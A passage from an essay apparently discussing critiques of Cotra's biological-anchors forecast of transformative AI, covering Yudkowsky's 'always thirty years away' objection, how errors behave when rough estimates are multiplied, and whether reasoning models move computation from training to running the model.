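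This problem is more serious than a wrong growth rate because it concerns the function itself. The penalty was supposed to represent what people knew in 2020. If it comes out the same in every year, the forecast doesn't account for algorithms that researchers have already found, and each new edition would give a later date than the last. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint, citing an old joke that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast fit this pattern, with a median of about 2050.

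One critic of Alexander's review thinks the whole method failed. Multiplying several rough numbers often gives a usable estimate because the errors partly cancel, but only if every number is roughly right. If five numbers are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. The critic considers it a bad sign that one anchor consists mostly of the computation done by nematodes, and doesn't accept that absurd estimates become harmless when they cancel.

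The argument about factors applies well to growth rates, because their errors compound. The difference between threefold and 1.3-fold growth a year is a factor of 2.3 after one year and more than 4,000 after ten. The objection to the nematodes is weaker, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of her probability and, by Alexander's account, the result barely depends on it.

The same critic regards reasoning models as just the sort of change that Yudkowsky predicted. Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times more training computation than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, so something else must have produced the rest of the improvement. A defender of Cotra replied that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

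Long reasoning lets a model do more without a larger training run, but it increases the computation the model needs each time it runs. Part of the fall in training requirements that researchers record is therefore computation moved from training to running the model.
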